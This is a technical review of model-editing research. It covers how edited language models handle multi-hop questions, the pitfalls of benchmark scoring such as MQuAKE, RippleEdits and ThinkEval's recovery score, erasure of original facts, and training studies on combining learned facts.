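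A higher overall score can also be mistaken for better reasoning. *CaKE* (2025) introduced an editor whose training text includes practice questions written by another language model. In Shi's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the editor raised overall accuracy from 71% to 75%, but its bridge accuracy was 27%, compared with 30% for plain fine-tuning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra training therefore helped only on questions whose answer was already in the training text.

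AlphaEdit shows the opposite pattern. Its overall accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was only 19%, compared with 71% for fine-tuning, but it answered 53% of the bridge questions correctly. Like ROME, AlphaEdit ties the edit to the subject's name, and bridge questions, such as the one about Lena Hart's head of state, contain that name. If the edit changes the second fact instead, its subject is the bridge, which the question describes but doesn't name. AlphaEdit models answered 6–12% of those questions correctly. Anyone choosing an editor by overall MQuAKE accuracy would pick fine-tuning over AlphaEdit, even if they mainly wanted the model to reason from the new fact.

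This probably explains part of ROME and MEMIT's poor results in 2023, since MQuAKE's questions name only the first entity in the chain. On the equivalent test in RippleEdits, Compositionality II, Cao and colleagues measured 4% for LLaMA2-7B edited by ROME, compared with 20% on Compositionality I. But the earlier GPT-2 averages show no such gap, so the pattern may depend on the model or on which questions passed the filter.

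"Fine-tuning" also refers to quite different procedures. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of LLaMA2-7B, and the model then gave the new answer to only 48% of the edited questions. Shi fine-tuned every layer, and the models recalled nearly all the edited facts. On Compositionality II, Cao's model scored 2% and Shi's models scored 76–80%, although Shi had only 25 to 40 of these questions per model.

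### What counts as a right answer

Whether an edit passes can depend on whether the test compares the probabilities of two answers or reads what the model writes. Suppose the edited model, asked for Lena Hart's head of state, gives the Emperor of Japan a probability of 5%, the president of Italy 2% and "Japan" 60%. The edit passes a test that compares the new answer with the old one, since 5% is more than 2%, but fails one that compares the right answer with the edited object, "Japan", as Ye and colleagues' multi-hop test does. If the model writes its most probable answer, it writes "Japan", which is wrong.

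Such cases are common. In Shi's tests, the written bridge accounted for 25–56% of the wrong answers to bridge questions after fine-tuning or CaKE. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of several models and editing methods, and in every setting at least 68% were not the old answer. Many were refusals or unrelated text. Checking only for the old answer misses most of these errors.

Free text gives a more realistic test, but researchers must decide which texts count as correct. *CaKE* and Shi, among others, accept an answer if the right name appears anywhere in a short output. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) requires an exact match. Shi also tried a strict rule that required the right answer in the first clause and rejected outputs that mentioned the bridge or the old answer. Fine-tuning's accuracy on bridge questions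 fell from 30% to 15% on Qwen2.5-7B, to 11% on Llama-3-8B and to 21% on Qwen3-8B. The strict rule probably rejects some good answers, such as "the Emperor of Japan", which names the bridge, but the looser one accepts outputs that mention several candidates.

The limit on output length also affects scores. One method in Shi's comparison, BRACE, trains the model to put a description before each name, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". Under the 10-token limit used for the other methods, BRACE scored 25% on bridge questions with Qwen2.5-7B, because many answers were cut off before the name. It scored 36% when Shi allowed 64 tokens and graded only the first sentence.

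Giving a model several chances raises its score. MQuAKE counts a case as correct if the model answers any of three phrasings of the question correctly. If a model had an independent 20% chance on each phrasing, it would pass 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). Answers to similar questions are not independent, so the actual boost is smaller. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) also reports accuracy per question, which doesn't include this boost. Shi used two forms, a question and a sentence to complete. Before editing, Qwen2.5-7B answered 40% of the questions correctly and completed 51% of the sentences correctly. Its score was 54% when either form counted.

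A model can also reach the right final answer through wrong intermediate steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if the final answer and every intermediate answer are right. This metric only works for models that write out their steps, so it can't be used on latent reasoning.

Test answers can be too short to be representative. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They began with CounterFact, the collection of false edits introduced with ROME, where 98% of the new answers are a single token for LLaDA, one of their models. Edits worked well there but failed more often as answers grew longer, while ordinary left-to-right models declined much less. A benchmark made up almost entirely of one-token answers would have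 hidden this decline.

### A baseline from the unedited model

Multi-hop scores should be compared with how well the unedited model combines facts it already knows. GPT-J recalled every fact in every chain, as MQuAKE's filter requires, yet it answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions before editing. After editing with ROME it answered 7.4%, a large drop of 33 points, though comparing that score with 100% would exaggerate the loss. RippleEdits checks that the model knows the separate facts, but this doesn't show that the model can combine them without written steps.

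The fairest comparison uses the same chains before and after the edit. Shi first asked the unedited models about the original facts in 213 bridge-question cases. Shi then took the chains each model had combined correctly and counted how many it still combined correctly after one fact had changed. Fine-tuned models still combined 35–37% of them. This paired score is more informative than two separate averages because it includes only cases where the model had already answered the same kind of question correctly.

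A baseline can overstate how often a model reasons through the intermediate step. For example, a model may have seen someone's name next to their country's capital so often that it can give the capital without working out the country. In a related experiment, Shi replaced the first entity with one that had a different bridge, and Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer to 8% of the questions. Such shortcuts therefore exist, but they can't explain most of the model's correct answers.

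Test results after editing can be inflated as well. In 31 of Shi's 213 bridge questions, the released edits and their rewordings happened to contain the answer, as when a rewording that mentions an "Asian country" gives away the continent. Removing these questions lowered fine-tuning's accuracy from 30% to 20–22%, while the unedited baseline stayed at 50–53%, so the gap between the two is wider than in the usual scores.

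Testing whether an edit preserves neighboring facts also requires a baseline. Park and Jo point out that a low score on those facts may only mean that the model never knew them. Shi avoids this problem by counting only the neighboring facts that the model got right before the edit.

### Scores in 2026

Shi's results from November 2026 are the most recent on both benchmarks. LEGIBLE had the best scores in that comparison. It is a form of fine-tuning that also trains the model to represent the bridge phrase the same way it represents the new entity's name. The table shows the percentage of bridge questions each model answered correctly without written steps.

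| Method | MQuAKE: Qwen2.5-7B | MQuAKE: Llama-3-8B | MQuAKE: Qwen3-8B | RippleEdits: Qwen2.5-7B | RippleEdits: Llama-3-8B | RippleEdits: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 | 31 | 29 | 29 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | – | – | – |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 63 | 49 | 56 |

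Failure on bridge questions is therefore no longer common to all edited models. AlphaEdit comes close to the baseline when the question includes the edited subject's name. LEGIBLE exceeds the baseline on all three models, and also does so under the strict scoring rule. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, LEGIBLE scored 78% against a baseline of 61%, while fine-tuning scored 38% and CaKE 42%.

LEGIBLE is weak at preserving other facts. After its edits, the three models still gave the right answer for 46–66% of other subjects with the same relation, compared with 93–99% after AlphaEdit's edits and 26–42% after plain fine-tuning.

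Other results from 2026 are less encouraging, though they come from different tests. In March, Cao and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B edited by ROME answered 99% of the edited questions correctly and 73% of those using another name for the subject, but scored far lower on compositionality. Their method, MEGA, changes the model's internal states while it answers, not its weights. On the same model, it raised Compositionality II from 4% to 25% but lowered Compositionality I from 20% to 7%.

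In June 2026, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues) tested ten editors on 839 RippleEdits edits to popular facts. On LLaMA3-8B, the paper's own editor, JNO, scored 72% on logical generalization and 58% on the reasoning questions, compared with 61% and 43% for AlphaEdit and 54% and 37% for ROME. These scores are not directly comparable with Shi's, because every editor also received automatically generated facts that should change along with the main one. The model therefore didn't have to infer all the consequences from a single edit.

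Extra edits of this kind didn't make the older methods reliable. In a separate analysis on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that five existing editors updated an average of 63% of the linked facts that should have changed, but also altered 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

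## Chains of questions that lead back to the original fact

ThinkEval, which Baser and colleagues released in June 2025 and published in final form in January 2026, directly tests whether someone could still work out the original fact after a model is edited. MQuAKE and RippleEdits give little information about this, since they mostly measure whether the edited model reaches the new conclusion. ThinkEval finds chains of questions that lead from a subject back to the fact to be edited, then checks how well each chain survives the edit. The question set built with it, KnowGIC (Knowledge Graph Implication Chains), contains 1,406 such chains, with one to five questions each.

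### Mapping what the model links together

The procedure starts with an unedited model and one fact, such as (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts). The model turns the fact into a question that leaves out the object ("Where did Harry Potter study?") and answers it. A simple program looks for "Hogwarts" or a listed alias in the answer. If neither appears, a person rewords the question. After several failures, the procedure discards the fact because the model evidently hasn't learned it.

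The model then answers the question again with its reasoning written out. These answers tend to mention related facts that the question didn't ask for, such as Harry's house. The same model splits the answer into triples. A person removes the false and useless ones, like (Harry Potter's education, covered in, series), and adds any the model missed, such as Draco Malfoy's place in Slytherin. The new triples go through the same cycle. A program joins the triples into a network and lists the paths of up to five steps from Harry to Hogwarts.

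These networks grow quickly. In one run that Baser and colleagues timed, the first cycle gave 5 triples and one path, and the fifth gave 83 triples and 133 paths. The whole run took about 15 minutes, including four or five minutes of human checking. When they tried GPT-4o as the checker, it found 86% of the valid triples, and 88% of the triples it accepted were valid. They estimate that using it would save 70–75% of the human work.

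KnowGIC covers ten kinds of fact from MQuAKE as well as the Harry Potter example. These are some of its chains:

| Original fact | Route back to it |
|---|---|
| Petronius worked in Rome | Petronius → Rome |
| Hillary Clinton's child is Chelsea Clinton | Hillary Clinton → her son-in-law, Marc Mezvinsky → his wife, Chelsea |
| Ward Kimball worked for Disney | Kimball → Jiminy Cricket, whom he animated → *Pinocchio* → Disney |
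| The Bakersfield sound comes from the USA | the music → Bakersfield → San Joaquin Valley → Kern County → California → USA |

The one-step chain is the edited question itself, so the results include cases where the edit simply failed. The longer chains vary in how strongly they imply the original fact. Kimball could have animated Jiminy Cricket without being employed by Disney, and the San Joaquin Valley covers several counties besides Kern. Three members of the research group reviewed 250 chains to see whether the implication held, and they agreed about 97% of the time. That is high, though outside reviewers would have provided a stricter check.

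Using the model's own reasoning is meant to find the links that model has, which may differ from those in a public database. KnowGIC does this only partly, because its facts came from Llama-3-8B and Baser and colleagues used the same chains for other models. Before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 81% of the questions correctly. For example, it named Blake Shelton as Nicole Richie's husband, but said yes when asked whether Joel Madden was married to her. If errors were independent, a model with 81% accuracy would get all five steps of a chain right only 35% of the time. Qwen's scores therefore depend on weaker chains than Llama's.

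### Deep editing

Baser and colleagues call a fact "deep edited" up to *n* steps if nobody can deduce it from the model's remaining knowledge by a chain of *n* or fewer steps. Formally, they treat the edited model's knowledge as a network G′ and define its closure, Ω(G′), as all the links in G′ plus every relation that a path through G′ implies. An ordinary edit removes (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts) from G′, but a deep edit must also remove it from Ω(G′) by breaking every path that implies it.

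The definition sets a goal but doesn't specify which link in each path to break, and logic alone doesn't determine this. When scoring, Baser and colleagues generally expect the links that start from the edited subject to change and the others to stay the same.

A test can prove that a deep edit is incomplete by finding a path that still leads back to the original fact, but it can't confirm that the edit has succeeded completely, because an unlisted path may still work. Baser and colleagues, for example, stopped expanding the Harry Potter network once it had 100 paths, and they note that more cycles would find others.

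### How the score works

The indirect fact recovery score compares each chain before and after the edit. For each question in a chain, Baser and colleagues estimate the probability that the model's response contains the original answer. They multiply these probabilities to get R before the edit and R′ after it. For a chain of *n* steps, R′/R is the share of its original strength that remains. The overall score is a weighted average:

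IFR = [Σ (R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ] / [Σ 1 / √nᵢ]

Both sums run over all chains *i* with Rᵢ above zero. Dividing by √n gives shorter chains more weight, since they usually imply the original fact more strongly.

Suppose there are two routes back to Lena Hart's Italian citizenship. One has two steps, from Lena to the Azzurre and from the Azzurre to Italy. Before the edit, the model gives both answers every time. Afterwards it names her team only 80% of the time, so the chain retains 0.8. The other route has three steps, from Lena to her coach, from the coach to a football federation, and from the federation to Italy. The model named her coach 80% of the time before the edit and does so 40% of the time afterwards, while the other two links stay at 100%. This chain retains 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The score is

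IFR = (0.8/√2 + 0.5/√3) / (1/√2 + 1/√3) ≈ 0.854 / 1.284 ≈ 0.665

A plain average would be 0.65, so the weighting matters little here. It also reduces the dominance of long chains in the benchmark less than one might expect. In the first version of KnowGIC, 360 of the 558 chains had four or five steps, and these still carried 56% of the total weight.

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't give the chance of recovering the original fact. In the second chain above, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 40% chance of getting all three answers. A chain that worked 10% of the time both before and after the edit would score 1. The ratio can exceed 1 if an edit makes a linked answer more likely. Comparing IFR between models is therefore risky, because a weak model can have a high score while its chains rarely work.

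### The Harry Potter case

Baser and colleagues illustrate the IFR score by using AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama-3-8B. They sampled five responses to each question from the original model and five from the edited one. Efficacy was 1.000, but 80 of the 100 paths back to Hogwarts were still active, and the reported IFR was 0.780.

| Length of chain | IFR | Chains still active after the edit |
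|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.200 | 1 of 1 |
| Two steps | 0.814 | 14 of 20 |
| Three steps | 0.736 | 23 of 30 |
| Four steps | 0.484 | 30 of 35 |
| Five steps | 0.402 | 12 of 14 |

When asked directly, the edited model in the first row still mentioned Hogwarts a fifth as often as before the edit, despite an efficacy of 1.000. Efficacy measures only whether Ilvermorny is more probable than Hogwarts, and with a single edit it can only be 0 or 1.

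The overall score of 0.780 doesn't follow from these rows. Weighting each row by its number of chains divided by √n gives 35.4/56.2, or about 0.63. The formula excludes chains that already had a probability of zero before the edit, but even excluding every inactive path in the low-scoring rows and none in the high-scoring rows would give only about 0.64. Mistakenly omitting the 20 inactive paths from only the denominator would give about 0.80. The 0.63 figure is therefore safer to use, and it still means that the short routes to Hogwarts were largely intact, which is the main point of the example. The discrepancy seems confined to this case, since the overall scores in the main comparison of editors match their rows.

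### Five editors compared

Baser and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other locate-then-edit methods, RECT and PRUNE, which restrict how an edit can change the weights. The table shows a robustness check on 100 chains. GPT-4o wrote three versions of each question, and the scores use the average probability across them. Lower IFR and higher preservation are better.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL: IFR | GPT-2 XL: preservation | Llama-3-8B: IFR | Llama-3-8B: preservation | Qwen2.5-7B: IFR | Qwen2.5-7B: preservation |
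|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.736 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.900 | 0.391 | 0.917 |
| MEMIT | 0.727 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.911 | 0.394 | 0.865 |
| RECT | 0.754 | 0.850 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.525 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 0.250 | 0.782 | 0.309 | 0.647 | 0.411 | 0.587 |
| ROME | 0.279 | 0.752 | 0.217 | 0.571 | 0.261 | 0.537 |

No editor does well on both measures. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and RECT keep most of the surrounding facts, but they also keep most of the chains that lead back to the original fact. ROME breaks many of those chains but loses a quarter to nearly half of the surrounding facts it should have kept. The main test showed the same trade-off. On Llama-3-8B, ROME had an IFR of 0.134 and a preservation score of 0.685, while AlphaEdit's preservation score was 0.890.

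The smaller differences are less reliable. In the first version of the study, RECT had a lower IFR on Llama-3-8B than AlphaEdit or MEMIT, but in the robustness check it had the highest of all five. Baser and colleagues attribute GPT-2 XL's low preservation scores in the main test (0.663 for AlphaEdit and 0.500 for ROME) to the model's small size, which they think leaves its facts more entangled. In the robustness check, however, GPT-2 XL preserved facts about as well as the larger models after AlphaEdit and better than they did after ROME, so the choice of chains probably matters as much as model size.

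The first version also covered only 21 edits, and the Harry Potter edit supplied 100 of its 558 chains. Chains from the same edit share many links, so they provide much less evidence than 558 independent chains would. Failed edits also affect the scores, because the original fact remains recoverable when an edit fails. RECT's efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 0.714, or 15 of 21 edits. Even successful edits only partly suppressed the original answer. AlphaEdit passed the efficacy test on 19 of the 21 edits, but the edited model retained on average 54% of its earlier tendency to give the original answer to the edited question itself.

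Scores also vary with the length of the chain. For MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, IFR rose from 0.09 for one-step chains to 0.92 for five-step chains, as expected if an editor changes the targeted answer and leaves distant facts alone. On Llama-3-8B, IFR rose from 0.52 to 0.70 at three steps, then fell to 0.42 at five. Baser and colleagues attribute the fall to the formula, which multiplies the strengths of the links, because a longer chain is more likely to include a link that the edit weakened. If every link keeps 90% of its strength, a two-step chain keeps 81% and a five-step chain keeps 59%.

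### When a low score means damage

Because of the same multiplication, an editor can lower its IFR by damaging the model. Usually only the first link in a chain is about the edited subject, and the other facts should stay the same. In the first version of the study, Llama-3-8B kept about 65% of the strength of such facts after ROME edits. If that average held for each of the other four links, a five-step chain would keep only 18% of its strength (0.65⁴), even if the edit left the first link unchanged. Much of ROME's apparent success on long chains could therefore come from damage to facts such as Kern County's location in California.

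Damage of that kind can't explain the short chains. A two-step chain has only one link that should stay the same, so it would keep about 65%, but ROME's score for two-step chains was 0.125. The edit must also have weakened the first link, the fact about the subject. This could be a proper update, with Harry now in one of Ilvermorny's houses, or the error that Ye and colleagues observed, in which the model gives the new object as the answer to other questions about the subject. IFR scores "Thunderbird", the name of an Ilvermorny house, and "Ilvermorny" the same as answers to the question about Harry's house, since neither is "Gryffindor".

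Preservation doesn't reliably detect this kind of damage, because the first version's definition normally excludes facts about the edited subject. An editor that erased everything the model knew about Harry, including his parents and his scar, but left all other facts intact would get perfect scores, with an IFR of 0 and a preservation score of 1.

Baser and colleagues also tested IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. On Llama-3-8B it had an IFR of 0.756, which is unsurprising because the weights still contain all the original facts. Its preservation score was only 0.729, and on Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.623. The model can't have lost the facts this score tests, so the added text must have changed how it answered questions about them. A low preservation score can therefore reflect interference with an answer as well as loss of stored facts.

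IFR also doesn't measure whether the model can use the new fact. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether the original fact was gone, and none of their chains starts with Ilvermorny.

### Who draws the conclusion

The word "recovery" suggests that the edited model works out the original fact. In ThinkEval, it never has to. Consider the chain that Baser and colleagues use to explain the score:

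1. Who were Harry Potter's schoolmates? (Ron Weasley)
2. Which house is Ron Weasley in? (Gryffindor)
3. Which school does Gryffindor belong to? (Hogwarts)

In their illustration, the probabilities of these answers fall from 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90 before the edit to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 after it, so the chain keeps about 70% of its strength (the product of the three probabilities). Each question contains the right answer to the previous one, so question 2 includes Ron's name even if the edited model fails to give it in reply to question 1. No question asks which school Harry must have attended, so the tester or a reader of the answers has to draw that conclusion.

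Baser and colleagues ask about each link in a chain separately because models often fail multi-hop questions even before editing. Separate questions show which links remain, whether or not the model can combine them. But a high IFR shows only that the premises survived. The edited model might deny the conclusion if asked, or might never combine the premises in ordinary use.

The score also doesn't measure how easily someone who didn't know the original fact could discover it. The network was built with Hogwarts as a known endpoint, but a person looking for a deleted home address wouldn't know which chain leads to it. They might still notice that the model's answers are inconsistent and use the inconsistencies to find the address. For private data, a high IFR is therefore a good reason to reject an edit, but a low IFR isn't enough to accept it.

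### Whether the original fact blocks the new one

If the original fact survives an edit, that could also explain why models reason badly from the new one. Asked for the head of state of Lena Hart's country, the model might still use "Italy" internally and answer with the president of Italy. Zhang, Fang and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) and built an editor, KELE, to test it.

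They began by measuring how strongly an edited model still favors the original object. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Their Retain Score is

RS = (Dₒ − μ) / σ

where Dₒ is the logit of the original object in reply to the edited question, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits. A score of 10 means that "Italy" is ten standard deviations above the average token. After using ROME to edit GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues added up the scores of all the edits in each MQuAKE case and grouped the cases by the total. Cases with higher totals had more original answers and fewer correct ones.

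This correlation fits the hypothesis but has other possible causes. A famous fact probably has a high Retain Score, and its consequences are probably well known too, so the model may have memorized the original answer to the whole question. The Retain Score may also partly reflect the type of answer the question calls for. For example, "Italy" would outscore most of the vocabulary after any question about citizenship, because it is a country.

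The erasure experiment is a stronger test because it changes the original object's score and observes what happens. KELE works like ROME but adds a penalty to the search for the output *v*:

penalty = max(0, Dₒ − Dₖ)

Dₖ is the *k*-th highest logit, so the penalty applies only while the original object ranks above position *k*. Raising *k* pushes the original object further down the ranking. The table shows the percentage of MQuAKE questions to which GPT-J gave each answer when the prompt contained only the question, when it also contained worked examples, and when the model wrote out its steps.

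| Editor | New answer: question only | New answer: examples | New answer: written steps | Original answer: question only | Original answer: examples | Original answer: written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 28.2 | 22.0 | 55.5 |
| MEMIT | 3.7 | 5.5 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 19.4 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 7.5 | 8.7 | 27.5 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 28.7 |
| KELE | 13.6 | 15.4 | 43.2 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 19.5 |

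Averaged over the three formats, KELE gave the correct answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 14.6% for ROME, and the original answer 13.0% of the time, compared with 18.4%. The gain in correct answers was much smaller on GPT-2 XL, from 10.3% to 12.0%. On CounterFact, KELE's efficacy on GPT-J stayed at 99.9%, and its score on neighboring facts was 76.4%, slightly below ROME's 78.9%.

After edits with either editor, more than 60% of GPT-J's answers were neither the new answer nor the original one, and the original answer made up only about a fifth of the errors after ROME. However, GPT-J couldn't answer many of these questions before editing either. When it wrote out its steps, it gave the original answer to 55.5% of them before editing. After ROME, it gave the new answer to 27.5% and the original to 28.7%, a total of 56.2%. The totals before and after editing also match closely when the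 prompt includes examples, but when it contains only the question, they fall from 28.2% before editing to 20.4% after. Reverting to the original fact could therefore explain most of the loss in the first two formats, if the questions behind these totals are largely the same, but it explains the loss less completely in the question-only format.

On MQuAKE, Zhang and colleagues applied KELE at layer 12 of GPT-J but left ROME at its published settings, which use layer 5, so some of KELE's improvement over ROME may come from the layer and not from erasing the original fact. Varying *k* is a cleaner test. As *k* increased, the model gave the original answer less often, but correct answers peaked at *k* = 1 and then leveled off or fell. The count presumably starts at zero, since no logit can exceed the highest one, so *k* = 1 penalizes the original object only while it ranks first. This means the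 best setting was the mildest erasure they tried. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger erasure disrupts the model in other ways. A control that suppressed an unrelated country just as strongly at the same layer would help.

MQuAKE's mix of questions also makes the improvement harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the edits move the origin of football from England to Hong Kong and move Hong Kong to Africa. Asked for the continent, the model edited by ROME answers "Europe" and the one edited by KELE answers "Africa". KELE's answer is an improvement, but "Africa" was already in one of the edits. Separate scores for bridge questions would show whether erasure helps the model reason from the new fact to one the edits didn't contain.

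More recent work supports the premise that original answers often survive editing. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) recovered original answers by switching off a small set of weights. This also worked for edits they hadn't used to choose the set. They argue that the original facts remain encoded and that the edit only suppresses them. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) reported an audit that recovered about 80% of edited-out answers without changing the weights. They caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove that the original knowledge is intact in the model.

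Even so, a surviving original fact doesn't necessarily prevent a model from using the new one. After Llama-3-8B was edited with AlphaEdit, many chains of questions still led back to the original fact, with an IFR of 0.678. Yet in Shi's tests, the same model edited with AlphaEdit answered bridge questions almost as well as it had with the original facts. The two studies used different edits, but AlphaEdit was one of the best editors on bridge questions, and it should have been among the worst if these surviving chains were enough to block reasoning.

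## Training experiments on when learned facts combine

An edited model may fail to reason from a new fact because language models are bad at combining facts they learned separately, even when no older fact competes with the new one. Researchers test this by teaching models invented facts, which replace nothing. Invented facts also rule out shortcuts that can inflate scores on questions about real people, such as remembering the answer from the training text or guessing someone's country from their surname. If a model beats chance on questions about an invented person, it has probably used what the experimenters taught it.

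### Two newly learned facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 trios of two spouses and a city for *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first titled "The Two-Hop Curse". In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

For 450 trios, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with the steps written out. The models could learn from these examples how to answer two-hop questions. For the other 243 trios, the data included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were used as the test. Each training example appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 question-answer pairs.

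After fine-tuning on this data, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance. Accuracy can miss partial learning, such as when the correct city becomes more probable but never the most probable, so Balesni and colleagues also checked the probabilities the two open models assigned to the correct cities. These were no higher than those of cities taken at random from other test questions.

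Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to get a model to combine the facts, and both failed. A model runs through its layers once, in order, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If training scattered the facts across layers at random and order were the only obstacle, accuracy should be around 50%. The researchers forced the right order by training the spouse facts into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the next 12, but the model still couldn't combine them. They then added a training signal that pushed the hidden state at layer 10 to represent the spouse whenever the model read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions.

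Their explanation is that the bridge entity has to play two roles. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay". Learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to say after reading the word "Hay". The internal state that leads to writing a name doesn't have to resemble the state that comes from reading it, so the first lookup may produce a state that the second can't use. Visible reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back.

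### Conditions under which models succeed

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts about a trio appeared in the same training document, with the spouse first. It then answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. This is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, "Showing" now follows "Russ" in the same text, so the model can learn a direct link between them without using Hay. Inserting a sentence or two between the facts, about the couple's heights and climbing trips, made little difference. Inserting facts about three other trios lowered accuracy, and inserting facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the model still assigned higher probability to the right cities than to random ones.

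The model also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, shuffled among those of ten other trios. Attention can reach both facts in the prompt directly, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights. This may help explain why stating an edit in the prompt often works better than changing the weights.

The experiment closest to model editing combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each linking around 20 invented people to real things. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and the model had to say who created her favorite language or when it came out. After training, Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps, which was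 clearly above chance.

If the model could answer correctly only when it knew the real fact, the 20% it got right amounts to about 31% of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. That is close to the 30% that Shi's fine-tuned models scored on bridge questions, which have the same structure. The match may be a coincidence, since the questions and training differed, but in both experiments the models sometimes combined a new fact with an old one but usually didn't.

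Balesni and colleagues could not explain why it helps if the second fact comes from pretraining. They ruled out differences in the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of rewordings. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the benefit depends on whether the model has practised combining that fact with others.

### People never seen in combined form

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they controlled all of its training data. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy. After fine-tuning on questions about single facts, the model recalled 97% of single facts about people in the test group but correctly answered only 1% of questions that combined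 two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Models with 354 and 774 million parameters did no better.

Karmim and colleagues then tried to teach the model to combine facts during pretraining. They split the people into two groups, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. For the first group, they added text that combined facts, written as sentences or bare triples, with or without the friend's name. The second group had only the ordinary biographies. After fine-tuning the model on questions about three quarters of the first group, they tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine mixtures.

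| Added pretraining text | First group: one fact | First group: two facts | Second group: one fact | Second group: two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the name out | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Triples that leave the name out | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

No mixture raised accuracy on the second group's combined questions above 2%. With some mixtures, the model had also forgotten many of that group's single facts, which would have limited its score anyway. But forgetting can't be the whole reason, because a Llama-style model trained on the triples that leave out the name recalled 99% of the second group's single facts and still answered only 1% of the combined questions correctly.

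The model may have reached 76% on the first group by memorizing combined statements. The fine-tuning data left out the test questions, but the pretraining text already contained such statements about the same people. For example, the model could have memorized that a certain person's friend was born on a certain day without working out who the friend was. Accuracy on questions that required three facts stayed at 1–2% in every group, as expected if the model had memorized pairs of facts. Karmim and colleagues likewise conclude that the added text probably created associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

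The model learned almost nothing about combining facts from sentences that named the friend. This makes sense because a model can predict the friend's birthday from the name when the sentence includes it.

### Which fact needs the practice

In that experiment, the people in the second group also had friends who never appeared in combined text, so the results don't show which of the two facts lacked practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that built KELE) separated these two possibilities in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026). They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbols instead of words, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The training data included 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop combinations built from 38,000 of those facts. The other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own.

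This gives four kinds of test question, depending on whether the first fact, the second, both or neither appeared in combinations during training. The table compares the standard model with a redesigned version that runs the same four layers twice.

| First fact practised | Second fact practised | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
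| No | Yes | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could therefore use a first fact it had only ever seen alone, but not such a second fact.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined the model's hidden states with the "logit lens", which reads an intermediate state as if it were the final one. By layer 5, the model had usually identified the bridge entity. They then replaced that state with one for the same entity from an unrelated single fact. Early in training, the swap made the answer wrong. Later it usually didn't, so different facts about the same entity had come to produce interchangeable states. This happened first for the practised facts and then for the others, at about the same times as the scores in the first two rows of the table rose. Once an unpractised first fact produces the usual state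 for its bridge entity, the rest of the network can work as usual.

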